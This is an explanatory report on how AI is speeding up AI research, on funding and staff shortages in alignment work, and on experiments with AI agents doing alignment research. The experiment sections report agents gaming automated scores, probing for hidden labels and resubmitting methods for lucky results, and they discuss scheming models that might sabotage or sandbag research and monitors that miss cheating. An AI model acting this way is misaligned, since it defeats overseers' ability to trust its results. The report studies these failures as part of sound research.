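In mid-2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied for the pace of its research. He started with researcher uplift. The people he asked typically thought that AI researchers had spent about half their time coding before AI tools arrived. If β is that share, M is the increase in code and AI speeds up nothing else, the simplest production function gives an uplift of

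U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This treats coding and other research work as neither complements nor substitutes. Kwa then varied σ, which here describes how easily researchers can replace one kind of work with the other:

| σ between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
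| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other research work are complements, researchers who can code faster spend the time they save on other work, so coding must become 23 times faster for total code to rise eightfold. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the increase in code at which these two effects cancel.

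The meaning of "eight times the code" is a bigger source of error. AI probably helps most with unimportant code, which would lower the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. An earlier METR trial suggested that developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, though the estimate was very uncertain. With both corrections, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. It would be even lower if researchers write a lot of barely useful code because agents make it easy or fun. But if AI also made the rest of their work 1.3 times faster, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he presents it as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

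Researchers who get more done still need compute. Kwa used a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute for experiments)^0.45

With no extra compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster. Doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Greenblatt explains the rule in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He considers exponents for labor as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change Kwa's 1.77 to 2.1 or 1.4. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress in his view, and larger training runs for the other third, which an uplift does not speed up. The effect on overall progress is therefore smaller than the research speedup:

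| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Research speedup | Speedup in overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Kwa, simplest model | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. The first three rows are consistent with that, but the staff poll implies a near doubling.

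Growth in compute also speeds up research. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by the same rule makes research 1.6 times faster every year. One year of compute growth therefore speeds up research nearly as much as all of AI's help to researchers does in his simplest model.

The rule also suggests a shortage of staff. A company that could move money freely between staff and experiments would spend 55% of that combined budget on staff, but OpenAI spent only 41% on salaries in 2024. If the exponent of 0.55 is right, an extra dollar for researchers would have achieved about 1.7 times as much as an extra dollar for experiments. OpenAI may have been unable to hire enough good people, in which case it was short of experts in the strict sense. But the exponent is a rough judgment, and 0.41 is well within the range Greenblatt considers plausible.

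### Later estimates

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison period given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

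METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, that would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7, which is higher than Kwa's estimate, perhaps because Anthropic had better models by October.

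The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

A randomized trial would be more convincing, but it has become hard to find people willing to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that so many developers had refused to take part in its newer productivity trial that the results were unreliable. It has since tried assigning people to different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in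 eight. That is a 1.8-fold speedup over the older model, on an engineering task with a clear score.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but the gains so far are too small to settle the argument about compute. If labor and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, four times the labor makes research 1.6 times faster when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, and twice as fast when it is 1. METR's uncertainty is much wider than that gap. With a hundred times the labor, the same two values would give speedups of 2 and 10.

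## Alignment research and its shortage of senior people, money and computing power

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI companies, universities, government institutes and grant-funded nonprofits all do it. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security, policy and programs that recruit and train people. Most of the available figures are for that wider field.

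### People and money

Nobody has a reliable headcount for the field. Marcus Abramovitch, who distributes grants in it, extended earlier counts to reach an estimate of about 1,400 full-time people in a comment on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, replied that this was probably too low because the earlier counts had missed company staff and academics.

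According to the summary *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that 3.4% of employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked on safety, or about 373 of more than 11,000. About 200 of the safety workers were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson doesn't define a safety job, so the count may mix alignment researchers with people who work on policy or content rules.

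Donors gave AI safety about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each funder gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
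| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another, and several of the 2026 figures are planned amounts. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and recruitment in 2024. Alignment research received only part of that money. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis that found $28 million in recorded grants for technical safety research that year.

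Even the full $1.85 billion is much less than a single company spends on making AI more capable. OpenAI spent about $4.7 billion on salaries and computing for research and training in 2024. The gap in computing power is even wider. In *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, Coefficient Giving's entire AI safety budget for 2026 would pay for that many chips for 12 days.

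### Many juniors and few supervisors

In late 2025, MATS, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a field with plenty of talented newcomers and too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring falls, so an organization with money may still be unable to take on another junior researcher. Such organizations look instead for people who can choose their own research direction and work alone from the start.

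Employers find such people hard to recognize and rely mostly on recommendations from trusted researchers who have worked with the candidate. Some told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Employers most want research judgment, which MATS calls research taste and considers perhaps the hardest skill to teach.

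AI tools seem to have made that judgment more valuable. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice when an AI agent has designed a program badly and tell it what to change, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite everything. They expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out other people's plans to fall within two to five years. Agents have improved a lot since those interviews, so the change may come sooner. If organizations respond by hiring fewer juniors, they will have fewer people to promote later.

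Training programs are producing many junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organizations and funders have published about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate of the size of the entire field. About 80% of those who attended MATS before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of the 2026 fellows did so, the field would need at least 1,600 new posts. Some people attend more than one fellowship, and Abramovitch's estimate may be far too low, but many of these fellows will probably not find jobs in the field.

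Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the review. Pivotal, which runs one of them, gives a range of 1–5% for programs like its own. These rates understate an applicant's chance of getting into at least one program, because people apply to several. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five programs would have a 14% chance of getting into at least one.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives a better indication of how many good candidates miss out. For its summer 2026 program, 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the stage where mentors assessed them. The mentors ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS offered places to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list, so by the mentors' judgment the program could have been 50% larger. Making it ten times larger would have required lower standards or more mentors, since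 it already had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. MATS had also cut the pool before the mentors saw it, partly to keep their reading manageable, so they may never have seen some good applicants.

The review also found that some fellowships leave places empty. This suggests money doesn't limit them, although it may also mean their selection methods are poor. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well.

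### Managers and operators

Generalists and operations staff may be scarcer in the field than researchers. Recruiters have reported that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a generalist, such as a program manager or chief of staff, often attracts five or fewer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also lists operational jobs among the hardest to fill, and points out that a good head of operations may allow an organization to hire several more researchers. Few training programs prepare people for these jobs.

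Some of this scarcity comes from what employers ask for. They want experienced generalists who know the field well and share its aims, but according to the review, they mostly find committed junior people or senior people without that commitment. One reader objected that environmental, labor and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people with experience building organizations. Employers might fill posts much sooner by teaching such people about AI safety than by waiting for candidates who meet every requirement.

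The same could be true of supervision. According to the review, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If so, managers from other sciences could take over some of the mentoring, leaving senior alignment researchers to judge which projects are worth doing.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

MATS has an interest in the answer because it describes its purpose as solving a talent bottleneck. It also receives money from Coefficient Giving, whose staff say that people are scarcer than money. MATS chose the organizations for the study itself and presents the results as a synthesis of impressions, without counting how many interviewees held each view. Most of the 2026 review relies on information from MATS, as its author warns, so it is not independent confirmation. Its author had also been in the field for four months.

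However, the study's finding that newcomers are already plentiful is more believable because it comes from a program that mainly trains newcomers and gains little by reporting it. The interviews are good evidence that managers think they have too few supervisors, but can't show whether higher pay would solve the problem, because managers only see who applies at the salary they offer.

### When the field was short of money

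In 2023, many people in the field thought its main problem was a lack of money. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that July, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, that for years grantmakers had had more money than projects they wanted to fund, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, including reports of a grant round that had drawn far more promising applications than it could fund.

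A commenter blamed the shortage of money on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had been giving money to AI safety on easy terms. This money had encouraged people to start projects, and when it disappeared they all turned to the remaining funders at once. American biomedicine had a similar problem after 2003.

Even in 2023, money was only part of the explanation. Staff at Open Philanthropy had told one commenter that they had too few qualified people to hand out grants fast enough. Another commenter calculated that Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant in 2022 was about $1.3 million, while grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and small projects, averaged $38,000. A small grant probably takes about as much work to assess as a large one, so a funder short of staff will favor large grants, and small projects can run out of money while the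 funder still has plenty.

Far more money is available now. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and recruitment to $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In 2023 a commenter from FAR, a nonprofit research group, said the group could definitely use more funding. In 2025 FAR received commitments of more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

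Funders now say that their own staffing limits how much they can give. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they distribute the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, each will handle an average of $31 million to $62 million. Luke Muehlhauser, the Coefficient Giving manager who posts as lukeprog, wrote in May 2026 that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year.

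The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He said he could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million well. He asked why Coefficient Giving needed more permanent staff to find such opportunities if experienced people hired for a month or two could find them. Muehlhauser answered that some organizations could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, while others were waiting for someone to assess their plans. He added that most of the new staff would spend their time identifying missing projects and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than answering applications.

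This explains Coefficient Giving's hiring, but it also supports much of Alexander's point, because an organization whose application is waiting for a grantmaker is short of money, whatever the reason. Coefficient could also ease its shortage of grantmakers by checking grants less. It has already done some of this, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 12 part-time evaluators recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round, though the head of the organization that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays.

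Small projects still seem to be short of money. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new program, received 581 applications and reviewers endorsed 91 of them. The program funded 33 projects, averaging about $30,000 each, before its $1 million ran out. If all 33 were among the endorsed applications, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million, about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend this year. Wentworth's diagnosis is therefore out of date for the largest nonprofits but may still hold for people with a good small project and no reputation.

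### Vacancies, pay and new organizations

Judging by its vacancies, alignment research seems to have too many junior people and too few senior ones. Fellowships turn away hundreds of people, while Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few had applied, and says it often hires fewer people than planned. Applicants are skeptical of claims of a shortage. Alexander described organizations that plead for more people, receive thousands of applications from very smart candidates and then reject them all. Employers can create vacancies themselves by setting a standard that almost nobody meets.

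Pay appears to be rising, although the evidence is a few announcements. Coefficient Giving is encouraging the organizations it funds to budget for higher salaries to compete for the best people. Resolution, a new nonprofit for rigorous alignment research, pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Those companies also want senior alignment researchers' skills for capabilities research, so the shortage of senior people is partly a shortage of money to outbid the companies. However, nonprofits don't add anyone to the field when they hire safety researchers from the companies.

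Still, new money has quickly produced new work where someone was ready to lead it. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, got a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, got more than $70 million for two years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman secured $10 million in 12 days for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

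Even with grants, these organizations could still be held back by trouble hiring. Resolution will receive $52 million of its $160 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving also wants dozens of projects that nobody has offered to run, and in September it launched a program to find founders for them. Muehlhauser says that founders are also scarce, but that grantmakers can find more by spending more time looking. If he is right, the shortage of leaders is partly due to a shortage of people to search for them.

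Employers have begun to recruit experienced people directly. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, lasting six weeks to six months, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Recruiting experts from neighboring fields is faster than training beginners for ten years, but these experts still have to learn which alignment problems matter.

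### What each kind of work needs

Even a field with enough senior people would not be able to do every kind of alignment research outside the AI companies.

| Kind of work | Main inputs | Need for unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Expert labor, AI for reasoning | None |
| Interpretability | Expert labor, a model's weights, moderate research compute | Only to study the newest models |
| Evaluations | Expert labor, use of a finished model | For tests before release |
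| Training experiments on large models | Research compute, access to a company's training process | Usually essential |

Theory is the cheapest kind of alignment research. According to Manifund, a fund for research on corrigibility (getting AI systems to accept correction) gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. The average grant of about $16,500 would pay a well-paid researcher for roughly two months. But theorists are using more AI, so they increasingly have computing bills. Resolution, for example, plans to buy AI reasoning for its theorists and chips for small and medium experiments.

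Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. They need its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most leading companies keep these secret, so outsiders work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects on such models. AI Forge, a US government program, offers about $1.5 million for a year to larger university projects on interpretability and related topics.

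Findings from open models may not apply to closed ones. In a project by fellows at Anthropic, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. This happened only when both models started from the same base model. Outsiders could repeat the experiment on open models, but they would need a company's help to find out whether its newest model passes on bad behavior in the same way.

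Even for a junior researcher, computing can cost more than pay. MATS (2026) gives its autumn fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Over ten weeks, the two total about $30,000, not including housing, meals and travel.

Evaluations test what a model can do, or what it does when it has a reason to misbehave. Anyone can pay to test a released model, often for a small sum. The agents that tried to answer the questions of two unpublished papers had $3,000 each to spend on Claude, though the experts' time to set up and grade such a test can easily cost more. Evaluations received 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024. Testing for specialized dangers requires specialists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes projects on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale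 harm, and on attacks by agents that can use a computer.

Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission. The developer can also decide what the public learns, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research.

Outsiders are furthest behind in experiments that require training large models. A researcher might think that rewarding a model differently would stop it from hiding its mistakes. A small model may be too weak to hide anything, so a convincing test might mean repeating part of a leading company's training. Resolution has ruled out large training runs. Its grant, Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, is about 5% of what OpenAI spent on computing for training in 2024.

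Donated computing power narrows the gap only slightly. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British research on the safety and security of AI agents $250 million worth of computing over five years. At $2 an hour for each H100, that would keep about 2,850 of them running, compared with the 1.7 million at OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on the newest models and large amounts of computing. It has given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. The money is partly for conceptual work that doesn't need the newest models or much computing.

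Putting a safety method into a product also takes more than money and good ideas. MATS found that this is a separate job at AI companies, because a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Outsiders can't study this work, and the companies usually give it to engineers who already know their systems. More fellowships would help little unless a company hired the graduates and gave them several years to learn.

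## What AI agents have and have not done in alignment research

AI agents could ease alignment research's shortage of senior people. They have already outscored human researchers on alignment problems where a computer can grade the result. But much of the field's work can't be graded that way, including deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become better than people at a task, the people training them won't always be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers study this problem with two AI models, a weak one that stands in for the human trainer and a stronger one that learns from it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., Anthropic, April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train the stronger model using the weak one.

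The student had about eight times as many weights as the teacher. The teacher looked at pairs of chatbot answers and labeled the one it thought people would prefer, sometimes wrongly, and the student trained on those labels. The score measured how far the student surpassed its teacher:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% scores 0.25.

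Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. Their best method scored 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. One of the simpler methods scored 0.75 by discarding half the training examples, mainly those whose labels didn't fit the way the student already grouped similar answers.

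The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, and these two were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. People chose a problem with an objective score for them, built the tests, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7.

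Tests on new problems are better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 when the student judged answers to math problems. It scored 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the human result. Another of their methods scored 0.75 on math but lowered performance on code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, which was not the top score, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would have done. The researchers suspect they set the trial up badly. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

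Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the math task, one ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer, which was usually right. Others discovered the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether their score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries but had predicted none of the tricks. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing tests that agents can't game. Checking the agents' ideas took the team far less time than inventing them would have, so it was not yet a problem.

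### Ten known failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the work to a much broader set of ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. The team overlapped with the earlier one, so this was not an independent replication. For each kind of misbehavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open-weight model. A training run took about half an hour on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each failure entirely hidden from them.

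The top-scoring method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking about six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting chips, while the researchers received $150.

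However, the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, luck alone would make the top one appear about 8 points better than it was. The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

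Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs, and these agents did no better than those in 30 runs without one. But people had already used much of their research judgment to decide what counts as deception and how to measure it, so the result doesn't show that human judgment added nothing. The agents also relied on past expert labor in the form of published research, as OpenAI's mathematical proofs did. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, and agents closed 29% of the gap with a survey of the literature and 21% without it, though in only one run of each kind.

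*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. In March 2026, its author thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgment in these tasks within 18 months. The August experiment doesn't contradict that forecast, because the agents started with questions that people had already made precise.

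In its most realistic test, the team used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's result was much better than that of April's trial on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The team also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

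A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor and the agents were all Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

### When nobody can safely check the answer

A benchmark can show that a model deceives people less often in tests, but nobody can safely give a far more capable model real power to find out whether it would behave well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear criteria for success, which people are systematically bad at judging. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team,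 calls some of these tasks "unsafe to verify."

Deciding whether an experiment's result applies to a new model is one such task. Suppose researchers train a small model to pursue a secret goal, and an agent devises a test that exposes the goal in 95 of 100 trials. A computer can confirm that count, but the researchers have to judge how well the result applies to their company's next model, which might have acquired a secret goal in some other way and might recognize the test. Experts could reasonably disagree, and they can't settle the matter by releasing the model and waiting to see what it does.

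They would also have to combine that result with others to estimate the chance that the new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming was 20% before the papers, and that each result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent results would reduce the chance to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless as evidence, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 50, or 80 times higher. An assessment that treated the results as independent would therefore be badly wrong, even if every paper reported its results accurately.

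Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of the same model are likely to repeat each other's errors, and agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually agents may use arguments that no human can follow.

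All of this can happen without an agent intending harm. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

The paper gives reasons to expect more undetected errors but does not measure how many errors reviewers would miss. It cites signs of trouble in existing models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

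Testing also takes human labor. *Automation collapse* argues that if people rely on experiments to validate AI-invented alignment methods, they will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, much as they would for methods invented by people. Agents would then ease the shortage of people with ideas but not of people who can judge whether a model is safe.

### Starting with what can be tested

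In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts many of these difficulties but still thinks automation deserves a very large effort. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and may not have enough time if AI greatly accelerates capabilities research. He also thinks an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. If people could eventually build a safe superintelligence, they could also build the AI researcher, which would then help them reach safe superintelligence much faster.

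Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The table applies his three categories to what agents have done so far.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical score | Reducing sycophancy on benchmarks | Agents outscored people in both Anthropic experiments |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and formal methods | Finding out why a model hides its reasoning | Agents ran experiments well, but reviewers rejected both of their complete papers on AI research |
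| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging whether the evidence shows a model is safe | Neither Anthropic experiment tested this |

The Anthropic results therefore cover a useful but narrow part of the field, mostly training methods for failures that people can already measure. They don't show that agents can discover an unknown failure, for which no benchmark exists. The experiments also used short training runs. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and experiments on those failures would be much slower.

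Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating it. He would then use large amounts of automated experimental work to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other specialties could use the AI to reproduce them. If they could, the same technique might help people supervise research they can't judge directly.

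Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on problems with known answers is enough, because nobody can directly measure whether a technique still works when the answer is unknown. Carlsmith agrees that this is uncertain, but in his plan the first AI needs to do alignment research only as well as the best people. He is cautiously optimistic that building it won't require major conceptual advances. Even so, he thinks somebody would have to combine many kinds of evidence to assess its safety accurately. His plan can get started if people do that well enough for the first such AI, but otherwise it could fail at this step without anyone realizing it.

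He also lists failures unrelated to evaluation. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or deliberately underperform, and a company might not devote enough time, staff or computing power to alignment even if the AI were trustworthy.

### Institutions that can use the work

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers hold back alignment progress more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption, made in some plans for automated alignment, that research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and so keep pace with the growing danger. Under that assumption, most alignment work might take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

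Anthropic's agents needed only five days and $18,000 for the experiments on small models in April, and anyone can download the code. Work on leading models depends more on the companies that own them. Only Anthropic could have allowed the trials on Sonnet 4's training system and the early version of Opus 4.8. A company also has to decide whether a new method suits its hardware and existing systems. Wen and colleagues name this as an obstacle even when a computer can score the research. More capable agents could help with the engineering, but they couldn't make a company delay a release while people examined the results.

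Computing power raises a similar problem. Safety research competes for it with capabilities research and paying customers, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence. Such a promise would be hard for outsiders to check. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, and some experiments advance both.

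## Whether alignment research would speed up more than capabilities research

Cheap AI labor should speed up both alignment and capabilities research, but probably not equally. Differential acceleration means speeding up some lines of research more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. If AI systems become far more capable while methods for controlling them improve only a little, faster research will have made the world more dangerous.

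The idea of deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, called it differential technological development. Bostrom argued that someone will probably break a ban on a commercially valuable technology, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. He thought people have more influence over which technologies arrive first, so they should delay dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them, such as vaccines against biological weapons. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, although he expected it to create new ones.

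In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) compare this approach with developing low-emission technologies to limit climate change. They say it works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. The effects are hard to foresee in AI, because alignment research that makes a model follow instructions better also makes the model more useful.

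### The argument from labor

Those who expect alignment to gain more argue that it depends less on chips. Capabilities researchers already wait for chips, so extra labor soon leaves them with more ideas than they can test. Alignment theorists need hardly any chips, and many alignment experiments use small models, so extra labor should produce more progress there. Alignment may also have an end point, because a method that keeps working as models improve would solve the problem permanently, whereas developers can keep improving capabilities indefinitely.

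But some alignment research needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic has argued that it has to build leading models to do safety research on them. Its interpretability researchers have written that finding every feature (a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept) in a model would take much more computing power than training the model did.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the computing power used to run models as one possible bottleneck in AI progress. Even an AI that works on alignment theory and runs no experiments has to compete with capabilities research for that computing power.

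Skeptics doubt that companies will assign much AI labor to alignment. Companies now put only a small fraction of their human researchers on alignment, partly because rivals are close behind. Those rivals will presumably still be close behind when AI can do the research. The usual reply is that a small fraction may be enough. If alignment always gets 5% of a company's resources, the labor spent on it will grow as fast as the labor spent on capabilities research.

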